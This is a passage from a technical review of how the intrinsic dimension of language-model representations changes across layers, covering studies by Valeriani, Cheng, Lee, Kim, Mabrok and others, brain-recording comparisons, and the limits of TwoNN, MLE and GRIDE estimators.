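Valeriani and colleagues report that meaning is clearest in the low-dimensional layers after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues report that it first becomes available at the peak itself. The type of data doesn't fully explain the difference, because Valeriani and colleagues also did a preliminary test on a language model, Llama-2-70B, using short film reviews. The dimension had three peaks with two dips between them, and neighbouring reviews agreed most often in sentiment at the first dip, at a relative depth of about 0.3.

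Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sequence, whereas Cheng and colleagues kept only the last one. An average can contain information about early words that the last token has not yet picked up through attention, and it can blur details that the last token represents sharply. Valeriani and colleagues tested averaging on an image network, where it lowered the dimension but did not change the shape of the profile. That result is weak evidence about the effect of averaging over the words of a sentence.

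How the two groups looked for meaning probably matters more. A trained probe needs only one separating direction, however little variance it carries, but counting neighbours works only if the label noticeably affects the distances between points. Suppose a layer places positive reviews at +0.2 and negative ones at −0.2 on one axis, and the reviews also vary along 30 other axes with a variance of 1 on each. A linear probe can then classify every review correctly by reading the first axis. But with 10,000 reviews, the nearest neighbour of a typical review is still four or five units away. A gap of 0.4 on one axis has almost no effect on which review is nearest, so neighbours agree in sentiment barely more than half the time.

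Suppose a later layer keeps the sentiment axis and only two of the others. The nearest neighbour is then typically within a few hundredths of a unit and nearly always has the same sentiment. The probe's accuracy hasn't changed, but the neighbour count has gone from near chance to almost perfect, only because the dimension fell. Both groups could therefore be right about the same model. A label may first become decodable at the peak, together with many other features, and dominate the distances only when those features fade.

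This explanation has not been tested directly. A test would run both methods on the same vectors, with averaged tokens and with last tokens, and neither study does this. The layers also line up less neatly than the words "peak" and "valley" suggest. The dip in Image GPT is at a relative depth of 0.4, which is inside the peak in four of Cheng and colleagues' five models.

If the explanation is correct, the definition of readout matters. The trained classifiers provide the relevant evidence on recovering an answer with a linear map, and that evidence favours the peak. The neighbour counts measure how strongly a label organises the whole cloud of representations. A fall in dimension can strengthen that organisation without making the label easier to read out linearly.

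### Evidence from brain recordings

Brain recordings provide another way to test which layers represent general linguistic information. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. For each layer of Pythia-6.9B and three sizes of OPT, they fitted a linear map from the layer's representations of the stories to the activity at each point in the brain. The layers with the highest intrinsic dimension also predicted brain activity best, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.96 across the layers of each model. In Pythia-6.9B, intrinsic dimension and prediction performance both peaked at layer 13, and both peaks developed over the same stretch of training.

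One of these results depended on the dimension measure. With the participation ratio in place of intrinsic dimension, the correlation stayed above 0.8 in all three OPT models but was −0.05 in Pythia. A likely reason is outlier dimensions like the two that Belrose and colleagues found in the larger Pythia 12B.

The 2026 follow-up tested whether high dimension itself makes a layer good at predicting brain activity. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello gave each word a random vector and passed it through a random nonlinear function, which produced high-dimensional representations that contained no knowledge of language. Even when their dimension far exceeded that of the language models, the correlation between predicted and actual fMRI activity levelled off at about 0.04, while the best language-model layers exceeded 0.1. High dimension therefore appears to be a side effect of representing many features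 of language. The layers that best predict brain activity also don't always coincide with the dimension peak. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that a model's representations of image captions best predicted activity in people's visual areas, as they responded to the images, in layers after the high-dimensional phase.

Cheng and Antonello also used the tuned lens to measure how well each layer can predict the next token. In OPT-1.3B, the prediction error began to drop sharply at layer 17, the layer that best matched brain activity, and the match then got worse as the predictions improved. The change was more gradual in Pythia. In the follow-up, the last layer of every language model had the lowest surprisal, while the best layer for predicting brain activity was 40% to 70% of the way through. So general linguistic information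 is available at the peak, but the next token becomes much easier to predict afterwards, as the dimension falls. The answer to a multiple-choice question is both a judgement about meaning and the next token the model has to produce, so it could become readable either at the peak or after it.

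## The profile across families, sizes and training

Cheng and colleagues found the dimension peak in five models, all with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and streams of the same width. Other studies have since measured models with 14 million to 72 billion parameters. Most of these models have a peak in the middle layers, and its height depends very little on the stream's width. The layers after the peak differ much more from model to model.

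### Comparing the curves of different models

Models differ in depth, so researchers usually plot dimension against relative depth. Layer 12 is a quarter of the way through GPT-2 XL (48 layers) but three quarters of the way through Pythia-1B (16 layers). Comparing models this way assumes that a deeper model spreads the same processing over more layers, which may not be true.

The main ways to compare two profiles are by the height of the peak, the depth at which the rise begins, the value at the last layer, and the correlation between the curves. Correlation is easy to misread because it ignores both the level of a curve and the size of its changes. Suppose the dimension at five layers is 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10 in one model, and 28, 29, 30, 29 and 28 in another. The correlation is 1, although the dimension falls by two thirds after the peak in the first model and by less than a tenth in the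 second.

*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) measured a linear dimension inside the MLP sublayers of Qwen3-8B on five English datasets and one Chinese dataset. The curves across layers correlated at 0.94 or higher for every pair of datasets, but the Chinese text gave higher values at nearly all layers, by about 6% of the sublayer's width. The ratio of the last-layer value to the peak value is more informative than a correlation about the fall in late layers.

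Peak heights from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the inputs. Longer inputs generally give higher dimensionality. Baroni and colleagues got their highest estimates from 100-word Wikipedia sequences, lower ones from 18-word sentences, and the lowest from sentences of about 8 to 13 words.

The variety of last words also affects the dimension, and the effect reverses at the changeover that Osman and colleagues found. Datasets with fewer distinct nouns have a higher dimension when all of the estimator's neighbours end in the same noun, but a lower one when the neighbours end in different nouns. A larger sample contains more passages per noun, so changing the sample size alone can move a dataset from one case to the other.

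### How dimension grows with width

Lee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models, along with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The Pythia models are useful for comparing sizes because they share a design and training data but range in width from 128 to 5,120.

Lee and colleagues controlled how much their inputs varied by writing a grammar that generates 17-word sentences with a fixed structure. By their count, each sentence has 12 slots, each filled by one of 50 words. In the basic dataset ($k=1$), they filled every slot independently, giving 12 free choices. In the others, they tied neighbouring slots in groups of $k$ = 2, 3 or 4, leaving 6, 4 or 3 free choices. With groups of three, "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" can occur, for example, but "strong French doctor" cannot. Each word stays as frequent as before, but the number of possible sentences falls from $50^{12}$ (about $2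 \times 10^{20}$) at $k=1$ to $50^3$, or 125,000, at $k=4$.

They drew five samples of 10,000 sentences for each $k$, took the last-token representations, and measured intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and linear dimension with PCA at 99% of the variance. More free choices gave a higher dimension on both measures in every fully trained model. But intrinsic dimension doesn't simply count the free choices, since the $k=1$ and $k=4$ datasets differ by nine choices and their intrinsic dimensions differed by about 25.

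Lee and colleagues averaged each measure over the layers of each Pythia model and fitted a straight line against width. PCA dimension followed the line almost perfectly ($R > 0.99$ in every setting). It rose by 0.46 for each extra entry in the stream on the $k=1$ sentences, and by 0.81 on natural text from the Pile. Intrinsic dimension rose by only about 0.002 per entry on both. According to these fits, widening the stream from 1,024 to 4,096 entries adds about 2,500 linear dimensions on the Pile, but only about 5 intrinsic ones.

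Lee and colleagues describe intrinsic dimension as stable, which is fair compared with the growth in linear dimension, but it isn't strictly constant. The estimates are only in the tens, so an increase of 5 is noticeable, and the upward trend on the Pile was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). The trend was slightly steeper on the $k=1$ sentences, but with only seven models it was not significant ($p = 0.13$).

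The growth in linear dimension doesn't necessarily mean that wider models represent proportionally more information. Suppose a few directions carry 90% of the variance, and the other 10% is spread evenly over all the directions in the stream. Reaching 99% then takes about nine tenths of the directions, so PCA dimension would grow in proportion to width even if everything important stayed in the same few directions. Lee and colleagues also tried the participation ratio but declined to interpret it because it came out below the TwoNN estimate. It corresponded to only 60–80% of the variance.

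### Form and meaning

Lee and colleagues argue that linear dimension, measured with PCA, reflects the input's form (the variety of its word strings), while intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. Part of their evidence is that shuffling the words within each sentence raised the linear dimension and lowered the intrinsic dimension in all the model sizes and families they tested. The drop in intrinsic dimension was close to zero for five-word sentences and grew with sentence length.

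They also compressed each dataset with gzip, which finds repeated strings regardless of meaning, and used the compressed size as a measure of surface complexity. The rank correlation between compressed size and PCA dimension was between 0.86 and 1 for seven of the nine models. It was weaker in Pythia-70M and negative in Pythia-160M, where a few directions with very large values accounted for most of the variance on shuffled text. The correlation between compressed size and intrinsic dimension was close to zero in most models.

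That correlation is near zero because two opposite effects cancel out. Among the normal sentences, looser coupling raises both compressed size and intrinsic dimension, so the datasets fall in the same order on both measures. Shuffling raises compressed size but lowers intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension therefore follows surface variety as long as the sentences make sense.

Differences in the last words may exaggerate the effect of shuffling. Normal sentences end in one of 50 job names, with about 200 sentences for each, while shuffled sentences can end in any of several hundred words. According to Osman and colleagues' results, more distinct last words can lower the dimensionality estimate when the nearest neighbours share a last word. The neighbours probably do share one here, because TwoNN uses only two of them. The drop itself is probably real, since Cheng and colleagues also found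 it in natural text cut at random places.

Shuffling also removes grammar and makes the text unlike the training data, so its effect can't be attributed to the loss of meaning alone. A more cautious conclusion is that intrinsic dimension reflects variation that the trained model can integrate across the sentence, while PCA dimension also reflects variation that it cannot.

### Peak heights in six smaller models

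Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, compared models from three families at two sizes each, using passages from WikiText-103. The streams are between 768 and 2,048 entries wide. In all six models, intrinsic dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and fell towards the output. (Mabrok calls this an hourglass, although the profile is widest in the middle.)

| Model | Width | Layers | TwoNN peak | MLE peak | MLE at last layer |
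|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 12 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 12 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 48 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 24 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

Within each family, the larger model's TwoNN peak is only 0.4 to 1.4 higher, although its stream is at least twice as wide. This fits the very slow growth in Lee and colleagues' data. It also agrees with Joshi and colleagues' estimates for 28 models, which mostly fell between 5 and 38 regardless of size. By the MLE figures, the dimension falls to between 47% and 64% of its peak by the last layer.

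Mabrok's study, unlike most of the others, used the vectors at every token position, about 1,800 per layer, so the cloud of points mixes variation within passages with variation between them. With this many points, a TwoNN estimate near 20 would have a statistical error of about 0.5 even if the points were independent, which neighbouring tokens in a passage are not. The small differences between models are therefore uncertain.

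The start of the profile depends on the estimator. At layer 0, before any attention or MLP update, TwoNN gave moderate values but MLE gave inflated ones, which Mabrok attributes to the nearly uniform distribution of the raw embeddings. Repeated tokens may add to the problem, because Pythia does not add position information to its embeddings and all occurrences of a token therefore have identical vectors at layer 0. The resulting nearest-neighbour distances of zero break both estimators unless the duplicates are removed first. Mabrok excluded layer 0 when locating the peaks. From layer 1 onwards the two estimators agreed closely, with MLE somewhat higher. An early rise is therefore weak evidence if it depends on the value at layer 0, but a rise between layer 1 and the middle layers is more reliable.

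### A second peak near the output

Before studying particular sentence structures, Baroni and colleagues checked the general profile on 50,000 WikiText sequences of 100 words, split into five equal groups. They used TwoNN to estimate the dimensionality of the last-token representations. Dimensionality peaked in the middle layers of all six models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-12B and Qwen-2.5-14B), and the five groups gave almost identical curves.

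OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had a second peak in the late layers. Llama and Mistral had none in these measurements, although Cheng and colleagues had found one in both families using shorter sequences and more distant neighbours. So the second peak seems to depend partly on how the dimension is measured.

Osman and colleagues attribute the sharp late peak in their data to the changeover between same-word and different-word neighbours, which may be part of the explanation here too. In the final layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of neighbours ending in the same noun fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in their most varied datasets. The dimension estimate can therefore jump near the output even if the variation within words and the variation between words each keep the same dimension.

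Cheng and colleagues' curves barely changed when they halved or doubled the number of neighbours, but this explanation could still hold. Natural text contains words of every frequency, so changing the number of neighbours may only change which words are near the changeover. A better test would be to repeat the measurement on natural sequences that all end in the same word. If the late peak remained, the changeover could not be the cause.

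The second peak could also be real. Baroni and colleagues found that the representations of matched sentences sometimes diverged abruptly in the very last layers, possibly because the model was switching to predicting a particular next token. Natural text has many possible next tokens, so preparing the output could raise the dimension. If so, dimension would rise as the model forms its prediction, at least on open-ended text.

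In models with a second peak, "the late fall" can refer to either the fall after the middle peak, which all six models in this replication have, or the drop in the last few layers, after the second peak. These falls happen at different depths, so a study that links "the fall" to readout has to specify which one. When both peaks are about equally high, as in the OLMo model that Cheng and colleagues studied, a small change in the data could also move the maximum from the middle of the network to near its end.

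### A linear measure in 58 models

Kim's full comparison covers 58 models from 14 families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. It is the widest survey of dimension across layers, but it measures something different from the studies above. Each MLP sublayer expands its input into a wider vector of hidden units and then projects the result back to the width of the stream. Kim applied PCA to that wider vector $h$, using about 100,000 tokens per layer, and defined the dimension as

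$$d_\theta = \min\{d : \mathbb{E}[\cos(h, \hat h^{(d)})] \ge \theta\},$$

where $\hat h^{(d)}$ is the reconstruction of $h$ from its first $d$ principal components. With $\theta = 0.99$, this is the number of components needed for the reconstruction to point in nearly the same direction as the original. Unlike a threshold on variance, it doesn't drop to 1 when a single direction dominates the layer.

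In 76% of the models, the middle third of the layers had a higher average dimension than the outer thirds. A model can meet this loose criterion without having a clear peak. Many of the exceptions had 1.7 billion parameters or fewer. Most of the rest came from the OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, whose profiles are fairly flat.

Baroni and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension in the residual stream peaks clearly in the middle layers of all three families. A model's linear dimension can therefore be flat across layers inside its MLPs while intrinsic dimension peaks in its residual stream. The exceptions in Kim's survey are not evidence against the peak in intrinsic dimension, and the 76% is not direct evidence for it.

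Kim also tested whether the profile matters for performance by shrinking the MLPs of four models and training the smaller versions to imitate the originals. Matching each layer's width to its measured dimension worked better than giving every layer the same width. The gain in average benchmark score was about 2.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and 2.3 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.5 for Llama-3-8B. Inverting the profile, so that high-dimensional layers got the least width, gave the worst result in all four models. Llama-3-8B did slightly worse with Qwen3-8B's more strongly peaked profile than with uniform widths, so the benefit depends on matching each model's own profile rather than on using a generic middle peak.

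### Changes during training

Lee and colleagues measured three Pythia models at checkpoints throughout training. Intrinsic dimension fell sharply shortly before step 1,000, and then the layers diverged, some to higher dimensions and others to lower ones. At about the same step, the models began to improve on tests of reading comprehension, science questions and commonsense reasoning. These results fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that Pythia's dimension was low at all layers at step 512.

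The timing alone does not show that the change in dimension caused the improvement. The same transition appeared on shuffled text and in PCA dimension, so it may mark a general reorganisation of the network. A more specific change also happened around step 1,000. Before then, the intrinsic dimension of shuffled sentences depended strongly on how Lee and colleagues had coupled the words. Afterwards, this dependence largely disappeared for shuffled sentences but remained for normal ones. So intrinsic dimension reflects the surface variety of any input early in training, and only later distinguishes text the model can interpret.

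The profile usually becomes more pronounced during training, but in some models it later flattens somewhat. Kim followed 21 training runs and measured unevenness as the standard deviation across layers of $d_\theta$ as a share of the MLP's width. Unevenness rose from the first checkpoint in 20 of the runs. In 10 of them it later fell by more than 10% from its highest value, and in OLMo-2-7B it fell by 53%. None of the eight Pythia runs showed such a decline. Total training compute doesn't explain the difference, because some small Pythia models trained for extremely long relative to their size and still showed no such decline. Conclusions about training drawn from Pythia alone may therefore not apply to other families.

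A much smaller experiment links the fall in late layers to generalisation. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, trained toy transformers on modular addition, a task on which a network can memorise its training examples long before it suddenly begins to solve new ones. During that improvement, a linear measure of dimension fell much more in the late layers than in the early ones. When Kang froze the first layer, the network still generalised, and the compression moved to later layers. Compression therefore isn't tied to particular layers, at least in networks this small.

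### Larger models, mixtures of experts and reasoning models

Most measurements of intrinsic dimension in the residual stream come from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

| Study | Families | Parameters | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Pythia, Llama-3, Mistral | 14M–12B | intrinsic and linear dimension, last token |
| Mabrok | GPT-2, OPT, Pythia | 124M–1.5B | intrinsic dimension, all tokens |
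| Osman and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama-3, Mistral, DeepSeek, Pythia | 410M–12B | intrinsic dimension, last token |
| Baroni and colleagues | Gemma-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2, Mistral, Pythia, Qwen-2.5 | 7B–14B | intrinsic dimension, last token |
| Kim | 14 families | 70M–72B | linear dimension inside the MLPs |

The main exception is Valeriani and colleagues' preliminary test on Llama-2-70B, which found several peaks. A single test can't establish whether this is typical of large models. Dimension is more even across layers in Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in Kim's survey, than in mid-sized models of the same family. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only at the last layer. There appears to be no published layer-by-layer measurement of a model above 72 billion parameters.

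Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts. They replace the single MLP in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, measured two such models with 3.4 and 8 billion parameters. In both, the TwoNN estimate rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle-to-deep layers and declined gradually near the output. The two curves closely matched when plotted against relative depth, and their shape was already visible early in training.

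The late fall in these models was modest. Wang and colleagues divided each network into a shallow part, the first four or five mixture layers, and a deeper part. Every deeper layer, including the last, had a higher dimension than every shallow layer, so the dimension at the output was still well above its starting level. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also estimates intrinsic dimension layer by layer, but it summarizes the estimates using the middle layers and treats the result as a coarse proxy for the complexity of the data.

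There is even less evidence on models trained to reason. Kim measured DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Its dimension was 26% less uneven across layers than that of the original Llama-3.1-8B, whereas ordinary post-training changed unevenness by at most 10% in the models Kim tested. One such model is not enough to tell whether the change came from learning to reason or from the extensive retraining.

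Some studies instead measure the dimension of the reasoning text, using one vector per generated token. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) generates up to 15,000 tokens per prompt and compares models by their intrinsic dimension at the final layer. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the dimension at every layer, from at most 30 generated tokens for each of 50 mathematics questions. Successive tokens of one answer share most of their context, so a vector's nearest neighbours may well come from the same answer. The estimate then partly describes how the representation moves as the model writes, whereas the peak in the other studies comes from variation between prompts.

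## Whether the estimators track the true dimension

The rise and fall described so far is in estimates of dimension, and an estimate can rise when the true dimension does not. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, accept the published measurements but prove that the true dimension of a network's representations cannot increase from one layer to the next. Since the estimates do increase, they conclude that the estimators do not track the true dimension, even in a relative sense.

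### Why depth cannot raise the true dimension

The proof needs a definition of dimension that doesn't depend on any estimator. Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution that the points come from, and $B(x,r)$ the ball of radius $r$ around a point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\ln \mu(B(x,r))}{\ln r}.$$

If the points are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional shape, a small ball of radius $r$ contains a probability of about $c\,r^d$ for some constant $c$. The ratio of the log of this probability to $\ln r$ is then about $d + \ln c/\ln r$, and the second term goes to zero as $r$ shrinks. TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) and GRIDE are all meant to estimate this limit.

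A map $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that two points never end up further apart than $L$ times their original distance. Such a map cannot raise the pointwise dimension:

1. Every point within $\rho$ of $x$ lands within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$. The ball of radius $L\rho$ around $f(x)$ therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$ did.
2. Take logarithms and divide by $\ln(L\rho)$, which is negative for small $\rho$, so the inequality reverses. With $\nu$ for the distribution after the map,

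$$\frac{\ln \nu(B(f(x),L\rho))}{\ln (L\rho)} \le \frac{\ln \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\ln\rho + \ln L}.$$

3. As $\rho$ shrinks, $\ln\rho$ goes to minus infinity and $\ln L$ stops mattering. The left side tends to the dimension after the map, and the right side to the dimension before it.

Most components of a trained network are Lipschitz, including linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, softmax, normalisation and residual additions. Chaining Lipschitz maps gives another Lipschitz map, so the true dimension cannot rise with depth.

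Standard self-attention needs separate treatment because no single $L$ works for arbitrarily large inputs. A suitable $L$ does exist on any closed and bounded set of inputs, which is enough for the proof. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context only receives inputs from such a set.

Schulte and Rügamer also list hard top-$k$ gating as an exception that affects mixture-of-experts models. A tiny change in a token's vector can send the token to different experts, so the map isn't continuous. The true dimension probably still can't rise in those models, because there are finitely many combinations of experts, the map is Lipschitz within each, and a finite union of shapes has the dimension of its highest-dimensional member.

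The contradiction is sharpest in image networks, where estimates climb steeply in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension separately for seven ImageNet categories in ResNet-34, with 500 images in each, and the estimates still rose. These results don't support the idea that the rise comes from pooling categories that lie on separate shapes. The theorem also covers such pooled data, because pointwise dimension is local.

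They then estimated the dimension of representations in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, on 10,000 WikiText prompts. They ran GRIDE on the last-token vectors at six scales, from the first and second neighbours (TwoNN) to the 32nd and 64th, and averaged the results. The estimates rose in all three models, mainly in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer read this as the same contradiction.

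### Last-token vectors and finite vocabularies

For language models, the contradiction is weaker than they suggest. The theorem relates the dimension of a map's input to that of its output, but the last-token vector at one layer doesn't depend only on the last-token vector at the layer before, because attention also brings in vectors from earlier positions. The theorem therefore limits the dimension of the last-token vectors only by the dimension of the vectors at all positions taken together.

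Suppose every prompt has two tokens, whose vectors start as $(a, 0)$ and $(b, 0)$, with $a$ and $b$ varying freely. Attention copies $a$ into the second coordinate of the last token, whose vector becomes $(b, a)$. The last-token cloud has gone from a line to a plane, so its true dimension has risen from 1 to 2. This is consistent with the theorem, because the two tokens together already had two dimensions.

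Schulte and Rügamer's experiments on vision transformers include a clearer case, in which they measure the class token, an extra position that collects information about the image. Its starting vector is the same for every image, so the cloud of its vectors across images begins as a single point with dimension 0. The dimension must rise for the token to vary continuously with the image.

An early rise in last-token dimension could therefore be partly real. Schulte and Rügamer propose a minimal test for future estimators, which is that their estimates should not increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This test is sensible for convolutional networks, but on last-token clouds it could reject a correct estimator.

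Their other result about language models is that the dimension is exactly 0. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many prompts of finite length, and each layer can produce only countably many vectors. If a vector occurs with probability $c > 0$, every ball around it has probability at least $c$. As the radius $r$ shrinks, the numerator in the definition of dimension therefore stays bounded while the denominator, $\ln r$, goes to minus infinity, so the ratio goes to 0. Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this to images, because it makes sense to interpolate between pixel values but not between words.

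The proof is correct, but I think it tells us more about the definition than about the models.

Because token sequences are discrete, the true dimension of their representations is 0 at every layer of every language model, whether or not the model is trained or the text is shuffled. It therefore cannot distinguish between layers, models, or normal and shuffled text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and a typical study samples 10,000. Once attention has mixed in the context, the discreteness is hardly detectable at the distances between those samples.

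### Dimension at the scale of the sample

The theorem concerns the limit as distances go to zero, but an estimator can use only the distances between sampled points. Its estimate can therefore be far from the true dimension, for example when the points lie on a line folded into a tight zigzag.

Suppose points are spread at random along a line of length 1, and a map sends each position $t$ to a point in the unit square. The horizontal coordinate is $t$, and the vertical coordinate goes from 0 to 1 and back 1,000 times as $t$ crosses the line. The image of the line is a single curve of 2,000 nearly vertical strands, on average 0.0005 apart. The map is Lipschitz with $L \approx 2{,}000$, and the curve is one-dimensional.

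The curve is about 2,000 units long, so in a sample of 10,000 points, successive points are about 0.2 apart along it. But a typical point's nearest neighbour is only about 0.005 away in a straight line, roughly ten strands over. Because the neighbours are almost always on other strands, the sample looks like random points filling a square, and TwoNN gives a dimension of about 2. With 100 million points, the spacing along the curve would be 0.00002, far less than the gap between strands, and TwoNN would give about 1.

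The proof fails to apply at this scale at the step where the constant $\ln L$ disappears in the limit. For a ball of radius 0.005, $\ln L$ is 7.6 and $\ln\rho$ is about −12.9, so the constant is still more than half the magnitude of the term that remains.

A network can raise the estimated dimension by stretching its representations, without folding them. For example, if 10,000 points lie on a strip one metre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, neighbours are about a tenth of a millimetre apart along the strip, so the width barely affects the distances and the estimate is close to 1. If a layer stretches the width to a metre, the estimate rises to 2, and if a later layer squeezes the width back, the estimate returns to 1, although the true dimension is 2 throughout.

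Ansuini and colleagues did something similar with real images by varying their brightness at random. This added a degree of freedom, so the true dimension of the input cannot have fallen. The estimate still dropped, because brightness now dominated the distances between images.

The strip example is also relevant to the late fall in the estimates. The theorem allows the true dimension to fall, but a falling estimate doesn't show that it has. If the spread of the points along one direction shrinks to a thousandth of its original size, that direction stops affecting which points are neighbours, but a linear probe can still read it by giving it a large weight.

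### How large the errors can be

Even when the true dimension is well defined, the estimates can be far off. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points at a time from solid balls of known dimension. TwoNN and the MLE both underestimated it, and the shortfall grew sharply as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours in the MLE didn't remove the bias, and the dimension of the surrounding space made little difference.

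The estimators underestimate high dimensions because they have too few points. With 5,000 points, the nearest neighbour of the centre is typically about 1.4% of the radius away in a two-dimensional disc, but about 84% in a 50-dimensional ball. The estimators assume that points fill the neighbourhood evenly, but a neighbourhood this large extends well beyond the ball for most points. On its own, this bias would flatten a peak rather than create one, since a higher true dimension should still give a higher estimate.

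With noisy data, the estimates can instead be too high. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of 1 to 8 dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space with a little noise. The estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times the true dimension, with a true dimension of 1 estimated as 18.7. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly drew no conclusions from the dimension estimates in the main experiment.

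These were hard conditions. If the noise of 0.05 applies to each coordinate, it moves a typical point by about 0.28, while 500 points around a circle of radius 1 are about 0.013 apart, so nearest neighbours depend almost entirely on the noise. Most language-model studies use far more points, and a model's activations contain no measurement noise, but small variations that are irrelevant to the question can have the same effect. Papers often describe these estimates as lower bounds on the true dimension, but Adly's test shows that they can exceed it.

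Using more distant neighbours reduces the effect of noise, but it may take very distant ones. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give the full set of estimates for the noisy one-dimensional spiral on which TwoNN gave 2.99:

| Neighbours compared | GRIDE estimate |
|---|---|
| 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
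| 750th and 1,500th | 0.997 |

The estimate is correct only when the neighbourhood includes 30% of the 5,000 points. Someone who stopped at the 200th neighbour would see values between 2.7 and 3.0 and could easily mistake them for a plateau. Discarding points, the remedy Facco and colleagues proposed, does worse here. With five points left, the estimate was 1.7, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 4.4.

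The estimators also assume that points fall at random, and they give wrong estimates when the spacing is very regular. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, placed up to 200 points evenly along a helix, a one-dimensional curve. The MLE failed to converge to 1, and the TwoNN estimate grew without limit as they added points. This growth occurs because every interior point has its two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so the ratio of those distances is 1 and its logarithm is 0. On a straight line of 200 evenly spaced points, only the two end points contribute to the sum of logarithms, with $\ln 2$ each, and the estimate is $200/1.386 \approx 144$. With 2,000 points it is about 1,443.

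Their alternative, IdEst, uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. In $d$ dimensions, the tree's total length grows as $n^{(d-1)/d}$ with the number of points $n$. On a curve, the length soon stops growing, which implies a dimension of 1, and IdEst gives this value on the helix. It would still give about 2 for 10,000 points on the zigzag, because it too depends on the distances between sampled points.

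No language model spaces its representations this evenly, but a milder version of the problem is plausible if the layers push prompts apart until neighbours are at similar distances. Part of a rise in estimated dimension could then come from more regular spacing.

In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) tried to correct for the shortage of points. They compared the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated samples of known dimension, and chose the dimension that matched best. In AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets, the calibrated estimate still rose and then fell, as the TwoNN and MLE estimates did. So the bias that Schulte and Rügamer measured on solid balls doesn't fully explain the rise in image networks.

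The height of the peak was much less robust. The peaks were between 17 and 37 when the method matched both the average angle between neighbours and the spread of the angles, but between 115 and 248 when it matched only the spread. Differences in vector length probably explain much of this gap. In a simulation with 70 true dimensions and vectors of varying length, matching the average angle gave an estimate of 22.8, while ignoring it gave 66.7. Huang and colleagues tested only image networks, but their results are a good reason not to read much into the height of a peak.

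### What drives the pattern

Schulte and Rügamer also found that the distances between prompts grew with depth in all three language models. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and the estimates up. In later layers, the far distances grew slightly faster, and the estimates declined a little.

The growth has to be additive. Suppose a point's first two neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1, which gives an estimated dimension of $1/\ln 1.1 \approx 10.5$. Doubling both distances leaves the estimate unchanged, but adding 1 to both gives 2 and 2.1, which raises it to about 20.5.

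Neither the stream's width nor the average cosine similarity between prompts explains the rise. The width is constant, and the similarity, about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia, hardly changed with depth. The vectors did grow longer, in a pattern close to that of the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer consider this growth the likely cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because uniform expansion doesn't change the estimates. The vectors must be growing more in some directions than in others.

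To examine this, they took the last-token vectors of different prompts, subtracted their mean, and computed the entropy of the variance across directions. This entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the GRIDE estimates. They found a similar match in vision transformers and convolutional networks. They therefore suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how widely variance spreads over linear directions.

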